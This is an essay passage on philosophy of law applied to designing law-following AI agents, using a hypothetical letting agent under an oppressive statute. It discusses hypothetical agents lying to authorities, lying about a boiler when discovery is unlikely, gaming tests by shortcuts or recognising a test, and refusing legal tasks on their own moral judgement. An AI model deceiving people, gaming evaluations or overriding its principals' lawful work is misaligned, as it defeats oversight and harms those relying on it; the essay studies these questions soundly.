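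Hart replied in a 1958 article. He thought the wife had behaved outrageously, but he saw only two honest ways to deal with her. The courts could let her go, or the legislature could openly pass a retroactive statute to punish her. Retroactive punishment is an evil, and Hart wanted the country to admit it was choosing the lesser of two evils. A court that declared the Nazi statute void would hide that choice. He also thought anyone could understand the criticism that a law was too evil to obey, whereas denying that it was law would start an argument about philosophy.

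Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, answered Hart in the same issue of the *Harvard Law Review*. He argued that the Nazi government had departed so far from the basic practices of governing by rules that nobody owed it fidelity. It had passed a retroactive statute to legalise political killings, and its courts ignored the words of statutes when this suited the party. Fuller also doubted that a court applying normal standards of interpretation would have extended the statutes used against the husband to a private conversation at home. Like Hart, he would have preferred a retroactive statute, but he wanted it to mark a sharp break with the past. He later listed eight requirements for making law: rules should be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials should follow them.

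Both men relied on an inaccurate report of the case. H. O. Pappe pointed out in 1960 that the court had not declared the Nazi statute invalid and had based the wife's guilt on other grounds. The debate still matters because its two sides give different reasons for refusing to carry out a wicked rule.

### Two reasons for the same refusal

Suppose a clerk receives an order, based on a statute, to list the Jewish tenants in a building. He could refuse for Radbruch's reason, that so unjust a statute is not law, or for Hart's, that it is law but nobody should follow it. In either case, he would not give the police the list.

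Raz agrees with Hart here and goes further, denying that people have a general obligation to obey the law, even in a decent state. His test of a government's authority is whether people do better by following its directives, and the answer varies with the person and the subject. An expert on drugs may have no reason to defer to the government's rules on which drugs are safe. People should refrain from murder mainly for reasons other than the statute against it. If Raz is right, a designer cannot justify a law-following AI agent by saying that everyone ought to obey the law. She can still argue that this particular agent will treat people better by following the law than by following its own moral judgement, and that may well be true if nobody has tested its judgement.

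Although Finnis is a natural law theorist, he would usually give the clerk the same reason as Hart, since he thinks an unjust statute can be valid without creating a moral obligation to obey it. He adds that a person may sometimes have to comply with an unjust rule because open disobedience would weaken respect for a legal system that is mostly just.

Dworkin used both reasons. In the 1970s he argued that American judges who hated slavery, but felt bound to return fugitives to their owners, could have found principles in the law that favoured the fugitives. In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), he wrote that the Fugitive Slave Act had given slaveholders a claim of some force, but that the slaves' human rights easily outweighed it. By contrast, he thought Nazi edicts had created no rights or duties, because the government that issued them was wholly illegitimate.

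### Where to put the exception

A designer who wants an AI agent to refuse wicked orders can write either reason into its specification. Suppose the letting agent's state passes a Tenancy Security Act. Section 1 requires landlords to register every tenancy. Section 2 imposes a $50 monthly charge on tenants in the cheapest flats to pay for policing richer districts. Section 3 requires landlords to give the police the names of tenants who belong to a religious minority, so that the police can take them to camps. Section 4 forbids anyone to warn those tenants. The legislature followed its normal procedure, and the courts enforce the Act.

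An agent could check Fuller's eight requirements with fairly little moral judgement, but they would not exclude this Act, which is public, clear and prospective. Hart made a similar point against Fuller when he observed that poisoners also have principles for doing their work well. The designer therefore needs an exception that concerns what the Act does to people. She could put it inside the agent's test of what counts as law:

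> Comply with the law. A rule that is intolerably unjust is not law.

Or she could make it a separate limit that overrides the duty to comply:

> Comply with the law, as the courts identify it. Never help persecute people for their race or religion, even if the law requires it.

Suppose the agent faces 1,000 tasks under the Act in a year. It has to register 900 tenancies, collect 60 monthly charges and send the names of 20 tenants to the police. A landlord who opposes the Act also asks it to warn those tenants.

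| | Exception inside the test of law | Separate limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sending 20 names to the police | Refuses | Refuses |
| Warning the 20 tenants | Sends the warnings, because section 4 is not law either | Refuses, unless the designer widens the limit |
| Collecting 60 charges | Collects them, unless it judges the charge intolerably unjust | Collects them |
| Breaches of law in the agent's own records | 0 | 20 |
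| Answer when a landlord asks whether the law requires him to report | No | Yes, but the agent will not help |

The landlord's question shows the main advantage of the separate limit, which is that the agent can tell him what the law requires and, separately, that it refuses on moral grounds. If it told him only that no law requires him to report, he could go to prison for relying on the answer. The designer could have the agent add that the courts will enforce section 3 anyway, but the agent would then be tracking what officials treat as law while using the word "law" for something else.

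Keeping the exception outside the test of law also makes the agent easier to audit. A lawyer can check whether the agent has described the state's law correctly, and somebody else can review its 20 refusals. If the exception is inside the test, the agent's records show perfect compliance. An auditor who finds that it sent no names cannot tell whether it judged section 3 too unjust to be law or overlooked the section, unless the agent records its reasons. In an oppressive state, however, open records show the government which agents refuse, and it could then ban them or order their developers to remove the limit.

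The number of refusals depends more on the wording of the exception than on where the designer puts it. In this example, the agent with the separate limit refuses 40 tasks because it still treats the ban on warnings as law, while the agent with the exception inside its test of law refuses 20. If the designer widened the limit to let the first agent warn people, both would refuse 20. The second agent would refuse 60 more if it judged the $50 charge intolerable. It also has to consider justice whenever it asks what the law is, so moral doubts may affect its answers to ordinary legal questions. In a study by He and colleagues, models tended to read vague principles broadly, which suggests that an agent might apply the phrase "intolerably unjust" to more rules than the designer expected.

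### What the survey settles and leaves open

Kolt and colleagues do not choose between these designs, but they say a robustly aligned AI system will clearly not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They leave open whether it should comply with laws that are not explicitly immoral but reflect or deepen existing inequalities. Their examples are taxes that harm most of the population but that nobody has challenged in court, and taxes that mainly harm a minority too weak to change them democratically. They also warn that AI systems might magnify the biases of existing law.

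People with different theories of law can accept the firm part of this position. A designer could write "whether or not the order is law" into the limit, and Radbruch's followers and Hart's could both agree to it without changing their views. The theories matter more when the agent has to decide how other laws apply. If section 3 was never law, then handing over the names may breach the state's ordinary privacy statute, and the police who detain the tenants may be committing kidnapping. A positivist would first have to check whether the Act had changed those laws.

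The position takes a side among moral views, and it should. Someone who thinks slavery acceptable will object to a system that refuses to support it, but his objection is no reason to change the system. But people who all oppose racial discrimination disagree about what it includes. Some would include university admissions that favour disadvantaged racial groups, and others would include a housing rule that does not mention race but mostly excludes one racial group. A developer who writes "racial discrimination" into a limit has to decide these questions or leave them to the model.

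That reduces one benefit of using law, which is relying less on the moral views of AI companies. The loss is small if the limit covers only camps and slavery, because almost everyone shares the moral view behind it. The loss grows as the designer adds cases on which citizens disagree.

### Too much obedience and too little

Kolt and colleagues warn that letting AI systems choose which laws to follow could make the law less certain, undermine its equal application, and eventually erode the rule of law. They observe that prosecutors already choose which offences to pursue and that courts already review statutes. But prosecutors and judges hold public office, and other institutions can overrule or remove them. If 3,000 landlords used an agent that refused to collect the $50 charge, a software company would in effect have suspended a tax the legislature had passed, and voters could not remove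 the company.

O'Keefe and colleagues describe why too much obedience is dangerous. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Replacing them with AI henchmen would remove much of that protection. O'Keefe and colleagues propose requiring the government's AI agents to follow the law, which would block much oppression because officials who oppress people often break the law to do it. In one of their examples, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop the medicine that protects the prisoner's eyesight. This violates the American Constitution, so a law-following AI warden would not do it, even without a separate moral limit.

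The remedy fails if the government changes the law first. A human clerk might still refuse to apply section 3 of the Tenancy Security Act, but an agent that always followed enacted law would not. If 1,000 clerks each had a 5 per cent chance of refusing, about 50 would refuse, and the police would have to work around them. If 1,000 copies of one model did the same job, they would probably all refuse or all comply. The model's designer therefore needs to decide in advance how it should act in the gravest cases.

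O'Keefe and colleagues also mention a suggestion from *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, for constitutional crises in which the law is genuinely unclear. Military AI systems could follow their best interpretation of the law, or they could take no part and leave the crisis to human soldiers. The second option would preserve the chance that people refuse orders, provided the army still had enough of them.

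O'Keefe does not ask AI systems to follow every law, so someone has to choose which ones they follow. Replying to a reader of the 2022 post *Law-Following AI 1*, he wrote that this choice could be made "ethically or legally" and could differ between systems. He thought a critic would have to show that the laws worth following were too few or too unimportant to bother with. In the later article, he and his co-authors accept that the moral legitimacy of law is imperfect, even in a republic, and they do not rule out AI agents that reason morally for themselves.

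A selective list of laws can partly replace an exception for unjust laws, because a developer who notices section 3 can leave it out. Listing only serious crimes would not help if an oppressive legislature classified failure to report as a serious crime. The argument that law is a more legitimate constraint than a company's values concerns democracies, so it gives little support for obeying the law under a dictatorship.

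### Should an agent ever resist?

Besides refusing, an agent could warn the tenants, delete the records or lie to the police. Kolt and colleagues accept that breaking the law is sometimes morally desirable, as in some acts of civil disobedience. They cite Seth Lazar, who co-wrote the survey, for the view that people's ability to resist the law is one of the law's strengths. They also think AI systems that never resisted the law would create new problems.

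Rawls described civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change the law or a government's policies. People who engage in it usually accept the legal penalty, which helps show that they are sincere and respect the legal system as a whole. In his letter from Birmingham jail, Martin Luther King quoted Augustine's claim that an unjust law is no law at all, but he also wrote that anyone who breaks such a law should do so openly and accept the penalty.

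An AI agent can break the law openly, but it cannot go to jail. If it refuses to report the tenants, the landlord or the developer may have to pay the fine, possibly without having agreed to that risk. Its refusal is closer to what Rawls called conscientious refusal, in which a person declines to take part in something without necessarily trying to change public policy. This is a reasonable model for the separate limit. The agent would decline to send the names and say so, but it would not deceive the authorities or sabotage their systems.

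Such a rule would sometimes have terrible results. If the police asked the agent where the tenants were hiding, a lie might save their lives when silence would not. The main argument for keeping the rule anyway is that agents make mistakes and people can manipulate them. An agent willing to lie to wicked governments would also lie to a decent one if a criminal persuaded it that the government was wicked.

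Lesser injustices usually leave the agent with lawful options. It could collect the $50 charge while telling tenants how to challenge it in court, or help them write to their representatives. Some conflicts are only apparent, because the law makes its own exceptions. Kolt and colleagues mention the defence of necessity, which can excuse someone who breaks a rule to prevent a greater harm. They worry about a self-driving car that keeps to the speed limit in a medical emergency.

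### Human rights law as the limit

Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could align AI systems with the human rights in international law, even where a country's own law violates them. Governments negotiated these rights and wrote them down, so a developer could use them as a limit without relying only on her own morality. Ondrej Bajgar and Jan Horenovsky, whom they cite, propose a narrower basis in negative rights, which require others not to do certain things, such as kill or imprison people.

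The proposal is strongest for the gravest wrongs. The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried leading Nazis after the war, covered crimes against humanity "whether or not in violation of the domestic law" of the country concerned. International criminal law now imposes such duties directly on individuals. This prohibition has a social source, so an exclusive positivist could say that taking part in section 3 is a crime under international law.

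German courts have also used human rights treaties to make Radbruch's formula more precise. In 1992 the Federal Court of Justice considered the case of East German border guards who had shot a man trying to cross the Berlin Wall. East German law, as officials applied it, had allowed such shootings. The court looked to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which East Germany had ratified, for more definite standards than "intolerable" injustice.

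Outside the gravest cases, the proposal is weaker. Most human rights treaties bind states, so a designer has to work out what they would require of a landlord's software. National courts may also give a treaty less weight than the designer does. British judges apply an Act of Parliament even if it conflicts with a treaty that Parliament has not made part of domestic law. An agent that put the treaty first would depart from British law as British judges identify it. So the designer would still need a separate instruction to put international law above national law, and would have to defend it on moral or political grounds.

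Many rights also come with qualifications. The Covenant lets states restrict freedom of expression where this is necessary for national security or public order, and oppressive governments routinely claim that it is. An agent would have to judge whether the claim was true. Sometimes the treaties are more precise than a developer's own phrase would be. Under the international convention on racial discrimination, temporary measures to help disadvantaged racial groups do not count as discrimination, which partly settles the question about university admissions. But someone who thinks those measures unjust could reply that the developer had chosen a treaty that matched her own views.

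Not every government has accepted these standards, either. Eight states abstained when the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, including Saudi Arabia, which objected to the right to change one's religion, and South Africa, which was then introducing apartheid. A designer who gives their objections no weight is making a moral judgement, though one that is easy to defend. The treaties help her much less with the $50 charge, because they contain very little about how a state should divide its taxes between rich and poor.

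## Does neutrality conceal a choice among the theories?

A designer who tells her AI agent never to help with persecution has plainly made a moral choice. Critics of neutrality suspect that a designer who claims not to have chosen a theory of law has also made a choice, without saying so and perhaps without noticing. Three objections develop this suspicion. A fourth comes from writers who think law gives too little guidance for the choice of theory to matter.

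### Does a list of sources assume positivism?

Suppose the designer tells the letting agent to follow the state's statutes and published decisions and to treat nothing else as law. She says she chose this wording because it is practical, but an exclusive positivist would have chosen almost the same wording because he thinks it correctly describes what law is. An agent following either version would draft the same leases and send the same bills, so an interpretivist can object that the supposedly neutral specification is positivist in effect.

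The table of design decisions in the survey by Kolt and colleagues is open to the same complaint. None of the interpretive methods it lists requires a system to look for the principles that best justify a community's legal practice. The survey discusses that kind of reasoning elsewhere as a topic for research, so the omission may only reflect what AI systems can do now. But a designer who worked through the table would not come across the interpretivist option.

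The best reply is that the list is a rule for finding the law and leaves open what makes it law. An interpretivist can accept the list if it is the agent's most reliable way of finding what she thinks the law is. Suppose the agent faces 1,000 legal questions, and the interpretivist thinks the listed sources give the wrong answer to 20 of them. If the agent also used moral reasoning, it might correct 15 of those answers but spoil 40 of the 980 that were right. It would then make 45 mistakes instead of 20, so she should prefer the list.

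This reply makes the list neutral in its justification, but perhaps only for a time. A later model that corrected the same 15 answers and made only four right answers wrong would make nine mistakes, so the interpretivist would want to drop the list. An exclusive positivist would want to keep it, because she never thought those 20 answers were wrong. If AI systems improve at this kind of reasoning, people who now agree on a list may come to disagree about it.

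A subtler version of the objection is that a designer who prefers listed sources because they are public and accountable reasons much like a normative positivist. Davis (2018), in *Law Without Mind*, describes normative positivism as the view that there are moral reasons for interpreters not to make moral judgements when they say what the law is. For example, unelected judges might leave such judgements to elected legislators. Davis thinks that Antonin Scalia, the American Supreme Court justice, arguably held this view.

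She can answer that her reasons concern software. An AI agent has no public mandate, and its moral reasoning may be unreliable, but neither point shows that a supreme court should avoid moral reasoning. Someone could therefore want an AI letting agent to follow a list and judges to reason like Dworkin's Hercules.

### Can anyone describe the law from outside?

Dworkin's work suggests a deeper objection to neutrality. In *Law's Empire*, he called jurisprudence the "silent prologue to any decision at law". He thought that anyone who says what the law is has already interpreted a legal practice and taken a view of its purpose. If he was right, a positivist who claims only to describe the law is offering one interpretation among others, and so is a designer who claims to be neutral among the theories.

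When the designer labels the $300 late fee "contested", she thinks she has reported a disagreement without taking a side. But an interpretivist who is convinced that the fee is illegal will think she has made a mistake about the law. In the interpretivist's view, the tenant has a right not to pay, and the designer has treated the matter as open.

*Is Raz's Critique Correct?* reaches a similar conclusion through Gadamer, who held that people can understand things only by starting from assumptions inherited from a tradition. Raz had criticised Dworkin for treating the nature of law as if it were one more question within American law. The essay replies that Dworkin was honest about where he started, and that nobody could give the account free of inherited assumptions that Raz wanted.

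The designer can answer by making claims about the theories instead of the law. Raz and Dworkin could both accept that the fee is probably illegal under interpretivism and that its legality is unsettled under exclusive positivism, much as an atheist and a bishop can agree on whether Catholic doctrine permits divorce. Her report would still reflect her own assumptions, because she has to choose which theories to include. An American might leave out the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who has had more followers in continental Europe and Latin America than in the United States. But people who start from other assumptions can point out the omission, and she can correct it.

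This answer works for a report, but the agent also has to act. Davis attributes this difference to the interpreter's purpose. Someone describing the law, or predicting court decisions for an investor, can set out every plausible reading and say how likely courts are to adopt each, but someone who wants moral guidance from the law often has to choose one. Davis points out that even a policy of choosing the reading courts are most likely to adopt needs a moral defence, since judges may share a prejudice that makes a bad reading popular.

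He therefore proposes "legal dualism", on which positivism is the best account of law for people who describe or predict it, and non-positivism for people who seek moral guidance from it. A designer might welcome this, because she could build a legal research tool on one theory and a letting agent on the other. But if a journalist and a conscientious landlord both ask whether the late fee is legal, they may be entitled to different answers about the same fee under the same statute. A positivist would give them the same answer and add that the landlord also has a moral question to consider. Dworkin would say that the journalist's list of readings fails to identify the correct one. Few positivists or non-positivists are likely to accept that the law itself depends on who is asking.

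### Do the reasons for preferring law to moral values assume positivism?

People who want AI agents to follow the law rather than a company's moral values usually give four reasons, which Lawfare's workshop proceedings call legitimacy, authoritativeness, precision and the ease of resolving disputes. Each reason seems to assume that people can determine what the law is without a contested moral argument. If only positivists are entitled to that assumption, the case for law-following AI depends on positivism, even if a designer words the specification neutrally.

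O'Keefe and colleagues argue that in a republic the law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values. They note that the two chambers of the American Congress answer to different electorates, so a bill normally needs wide support to pass, and that independent courts check statutes against constitutional rights. AI developers, by contrast, are a small and unrepresentative group.

If exclusive positivism is true, this argument supports every norm the agent follows as law, because some institution made each one. It does not support what the agent does where the law is unsettled. If interpretivism is true, the law also includes principles that nobody voted for. An interpretivist can reply that these principles owe their standing to the votes and judgments they justify. This is a good reply when only one principle fits the past decisions. When two fit, as in Mrs McLoughlin's case,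 the agent has to choose between them on moral grounds, and the company that trained it will have influenced the choice.

Kolt and colleagues mention a second source of legitimacy, a society's acceptance of the content of its legal rules. This suits interpretivism better, because people can accept a principle against profiting from one's own wrong without anyone having enacted it. The match is still imperfect, because interpretivists care about which principles really justify legal practice, and a society might not accept them.

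Lawyers largely agree on where to look for the law, while morality has no comparable list of sources. An exclusive positivist would say that an agent that has read the legal sources correctly has found the law, but an interpretivist would say it has found the materials it must interpret. Two agents could then read the same materials and reach different conclusions. The materials still rule out many answers, so even an interpretivist agent has less freedom than one that simply asks what is right.

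O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that law-following agents will need at least "descriptive ethical reasoning" to understand the law. For example, an agent might investigate what people in the state regard as unconscionable. A positivist can treat the result as a social fact, but an interpretivist would want to know whether the late fee really is unconscionable, which a survey of opinion can't settle.

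Legal prohibitions are often clearer than moral ones. For example, a rent cap of 5 per cent is easier to apply than an instruction not to be greedy. An exclusive positivist can usually rely on the number if the courts do. For an interpretivist, the law may be less precise than the text, because the principle behind the cap may also cover the 179-day leases.

**Settling disputes.** Courts can end an argument about the law, and ethics has no equivalent. This reason is strong under both theories, because positivists and interpretivists agree that the losing party must normally obey a court's order. They disagree about how the order affects the law. An exclusive positivist thinks a binding ruling on the late fee settles its legal status. An interpretivist thinks the court might have made a mistake, so her agent may have to consider whether a later court should follow the ruling. Under either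 theory, the ruling comes after the agent has drafted the lease. Davis makes a similar point about self-driving cars, whose makers must decide how to program them for emergencies long before any judge reviews their reasoning.

The best reply to the whole objection is that the case for law over values is comparative. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that there is "considerable disagreement about the content of law", and claim only that people can assess legal arguments more easily, and with less controversy, than moral ones. An interpretivist can agree, because the list of sources, the test of fit and the courts all make legal argument more disciplined than open moral debate.

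This reply saves the argument but leaves it weaker under interpretivism, especially in contested cases, where the agent has to rely most on its own moral judgement. Hernandez Delgado's worry that following the spirit of the law turns into aligning an agent with values applies most strongly in those cases. A designer can use the four reasons to explain why her agent should not lie about the boiler, and she needs no theory of law to do so. To explain why it should ignore every principle that no institution has announced, she also needs either positivism or evidence that the agent reasons badly about such principles.

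### Is law too indeterminate to guide an agent?

Some writers think that positivists and interpretivists both exaggerate how much the law decides. In 1950 the American legal realist Karl Llewellyn showed that many canons for interpreting statutes come in opposing pairs. Under one canon, a statute cannot go beyond its text, but under its opposite, a court may go beyond the text to carry out the statute's purpose. A lawyer defending the 179-day leases would cite the first, and one attacking them would cite the second. These opposing pairs are a difficulty for Kolt and colleagues, who list canons among the law's remedies for ambiguity.

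From the 1970s, members of the critical legal studies movement argued that legal doctrine contains opposing commitments, such as freedom of contract and protection for the weaker party, so a skilled lawyer can justify either result. In their view, the judge's politics then decides which one wins. If this is true of law in general, "follow the law" gives an agent no real instruction, and choosing a theory of law will not supply one.

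Davis reports that most legal theorists since the realists have accepted that law is significantly indeterminate. The difficult question is how far that indeterminacy extends. In a 1987 reply to the critical writers, the legal scholar Lawrence Solum distinguished indeterminate law from underdeterminate law, which rules out many results without selecting one. The statute on unconscionable lease terms may not settle whether a $300 fee is allowed, but no competent lawyer would argue that it entitles the landlord to the tenant's car. Reported appeals also make the law look more uncertain than it is, because people rarely litigate easy questions. An agent that avoided everything the law plainly forbids would already behave very differently from an AI henchman.

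A critical writer could respond that plain cases seem plain only because lawyers have similar training and share assumptions about property and contract. Even if this is right, the designer can still use their agreement, because she only needs to know what lawyers would consistently accept, not why. The response is a bigger problem for the argument from legitimacy, because if a profession's shared outlook produces the clear answers, an agent that follows the law is partly following lawyers' values. Lawyers are a larger and more varied group than the staff of an AI company, but voters did not choose them either.

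### What does an agent lose by reasoning morally about the law?

Raz thought that law could guide people only if they could identify it without reopening the questions it was meant to settle. He was writing about people, who have their own reasons for acting. It is doubtful whether an AI agent has any, but the landlord it works for does. We can therefore ask whether the landlord will treat his tenants better if his agent follows the law's directives or if it weighs the reasons behind them itself.

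Suppose a statute requires 24 hours' notice before a landlord enters a flat. The legislature had to weigh the tenants' privacy against the need for repairs, and an agent that accepts the figure benefits from that decision. If the agent instead works out for itself how much notice is fair, it may decide that two hours is enough for a tenant who works at home, and any error in its judgement will affect her. Even if its judgement is good, she has read the statute and expects 24 hours, and she cannot plan her day when she doesn't know how much notice the agent will decide to give.

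An interpretivist would not normally tell the agent to reason this way. The principle that people should be able to rely on published rules is a strong moral reason to keep to 24 hours, so her agent and a positivist's agent would probably send the same notice. If the statute required only "reasonable notice", both agents would have to judge what was reasonable, with no decision by the legislature to rely on. Raz's argument therefore gives a designer the most reason to prefer positivism where the sources give an answer and an interpretivist agent might depart from it.

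The 1911 decision is such a case. It lets the landlord bill a departed tenant for $9,600, and the state's courts still apply it. An agent that asks whether the decision fits the rest of contract law and is fair, instead of just following it, reopens a question that an authoritative court has answered.

The risk grows if many landlords use the same model. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) warns of a "legal monoculture", in which AI agents built on a few underlying models share a narrow set of legal values. Its main concern is agents that write and interpret law for public bodies, but the point also applies to agents acting for landlords. A human landlord who reasons badly about fairness harms his own tenants, but if 3,000 landlords use agents that share a moral error, they will all apply the same mistaken view of the law, and there may be no neighbouring landlord whose different practice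 reveals it.

The interpretivist answers that the agent would otherwise misstate people's rights. If the 1911 decision was a mistake, an agent that demands $9,600 is claiming money the tenant does not owe, and she may pay because she cannot afford to challenge the bill. Using a simple and predictable method does not make the agent's demand correct. An exclusive positivist will deny that the agent has misstated anything, because the tenant does owe the money until a court or legislature changes the rule. The two cannot settle this by comparing how easy their tests are to apply, since they disagree about what the tests are supposed to find.

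*Is Raz's Critique Correct?* offers the interpretivist some further support. On its account, authority rests on shared beliefs and values and lapses when those beliefs no longer support it. After decades of criticism, the 1911 rule may have little authority left for the agent to respect. But somebody has to judge when a rule has lost its authority, and if every agent judges for itself, landlords and tenants lose the settled answer that made the court's authority useful.

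Even an interpretivist might decide that an AI agent should not be the one to correct the court. She could have it follow the decision but also tell the tenant that there are serious grounds for a challenge. The landlord may not want an agent that tells his tenants this, and he will lose money if they act on it.

### Can a specification ignore why an agent complies?

Two agents could follow the same law for different reasons. Kolt distinguishes instrumental theories of compliance, in which people obey because of incentives, from normative theories, in which they obey because of their attitudes and beliefs. He cites Austin and Holmes as examples of the instrumental approach, and Hart's internal point of view, which treats rules as standards of conduct, as an example of the normative one.

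It is difficult to leave this open by specifying only what the agent does, because an agent moved by penalties behaves differently when it is unlikely to be caught. Suppose that by lying about the boiler the agent can let the flat a month sooner and earn $1,200. The fine is $10,000 and the chance of discovery is 5 per cent, so the expected fine is $500. An agent that considers only money will lie, but it would tell the truth if the chance of discovery rose above 12 per cent. An agent that treats the statute as a standard tells the truth in both cases.

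Davis describes a court that objected to the first way of thinking. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a motorist sued over injuries from a fire in a Ford Pinto, whose design made rear-end collisions unusually dangerous. The California court held that a manufacturer could owe punitive damages if it treated compensation as "a part of the cost of doing business" instead of fixing a defect. But as Davis recognises, a company can factor in punitive damages too. Larger penalties may change what such a company does without making it treat the law as more than a price.

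Penalties may also work less well on AI agents than on people. Kolt lists penalties lawmakers might use, such as disabling an agent, removing it from a register, confiscating its assets or destroying it. But he argues that developers may not want to build in penalties that would lose them business, that people may be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are, and that nobody knows whether such threats would deter an agent, whose motives may be very unlike a person's or a company's. Lawfare's proceedings add that an agent built only to carry out its principal's intentions would by default lack the fear of prison, concern for reputation and personal morality that restrain human officials.

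Kolt therefore finds Hart's internal point of view attractive as a model for AI agents, though he doubts that researchers know how to produce it. Making agents follow instructions reliably is already hard, and making them regard themselves as bound by duty would be harder. Tests may not help much, because AI agents often find shortcuts that score well without achieving what the test was meant to measure.

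O'Keefe and colleagues lower the requirement. They leave open whether an AI can really have an internal point of view, and argue that designers can build one to act like someone who thinks the law imposes obligations. The letting agent's designer could write:

> If an act is illegal, do not consider the size of the penalty or the chance of discovery as reasons for doing it.

She could then give the agent pairs of tasks that differ only in how likely anyone is to discover a breach. If it lies about the boiler only when the tenant cannot find out, it has failed. If it passes, she has some evidence that it follows the rule, although it might have recognised the test.

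The designer cannot be neutral about the effects of motive, then, but this commits her to very little about the nature of law. Raz, Hart and Dworkin could all accept her clause, since none of them thinks a legal duty is just the risk of a penalty. The clause does conflict with an agent modelled on Holmes's "bad man". The philosopher David Luban distinguishes this figure from a "very bad man", who breaks a contract, refuses to pay and then obstructs the people collecting the debt. O'Keefe and colleagues, who cite Luban, think an AI henchman is more like the very bad man than the bad man, at least on Luban's reading of Holmes.

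Kolt also suggests, less neutrally, that an agent with the internal point of view might respect the spirit of the law as well as its letter. He quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI all the world's financial information and laws and telling it to seek "maximum profit legally". Schneier expects it to find loopholes that people may never notice.

But accepting a rule does not settle what the rule covers. An exclusive positivist's agent could fully accept the rent cap, never consider whether it might be caught, and still offer 179-day leases. An interpretivist's agent with the same attitude might refuse. If the designer wants her agent to avoid such loopholes, she has to tell it to, or adopt a theory of law under which the leases are already illegal.

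### What would an open choice cost?

The designer of a neutral specification still has to pick a default for contested cases. If she presents the specification as neutral, tenants and regulators may not realise that she has made a decision they could challenge. She could avoid this by openly stating a test of law.

A designer could adopt a source-based test, under which only enacted or decided norms count as law. Landlords, tenants and auditors could then look up most of what the agent relies on, and the agent would keep the benefit that Raz thinks law provides. But if interpretivists are correct, some people have rights that depend on principles no institution has announced, and the test would disregard those rights. The agent would deny that the tenant had such a right, whereas a more cautious agent would tell her that lawyers disagree. The test would also leave profitable loopholes open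 unless the designer added a separate rule against them. Adopting it would commit the designer to a disputed philosophical claim, although the same test, offered as a working rule, would produce the same leases.

An interpretivist test would close some of those loopholes and let the agent recognise rights that the sources do not state. But a company's model would then be making moral judgements about thousands of people's legal rights, with few rulings to check them against. Critics of value-alignment wanted to avoid a similar situation, but here the company would describe its model's moral conclusions as the law.

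Davis would not give such work to AI. He argued in 2018 that human beings should interpret the law whenever doing so requires moral judgement, because AI might predict people's moral judgements but probably could not make its own. Language models can now argue at length about what is fair, which makes his prediction less certain but leaves open the question of who authorised them to decide. Keeping a person in charge of these cases would resolve that question, but the landlord would lose much of the speed he bought the agent for.

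The remaining option is for a legislature to choose the test. O'Keefe and colleagues draft several duties that it might impose. For example, developers would have to take reasonable care to ensure that their agents follow the law, and anyone who deployed an agent that did not would be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. None of the drafts defines "law". A legislature could add a definition:

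> In this Act, "law" means the constitution, statutes, regulations and published court decisions of this state.

Legislatures often define words for a single Act, and this definition would likewise not commit anyone to a view about what law is. Something similar already happens in company law. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a Delaware court's statement that directors fail to act in good faith if they intend "to violate applicable positive law". "Positive law" usually means law that an institution has laid down, and directors can follow the rule without knowing Raz's theory of law. But an elected legislature has the authority to make this choice for everyone in the state, and an AI company does not.

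Judges could still disagree about how to interpret a statutory definition. An interpretivist judge, for example, might hold that a published decision includes the principles that justify it. The definition could also produce inconsistent results. If an unannounced principle already made the late fee illegal, a human landlord who charged it would be breaking the law, but a developer whose agent charged it might have met her duty under the Act. States could choose different definitions, so an agent working in several states would need a different test in each. A government could also write a narrow definition to free its own AI agents from constitutional principles that bind its human officials.
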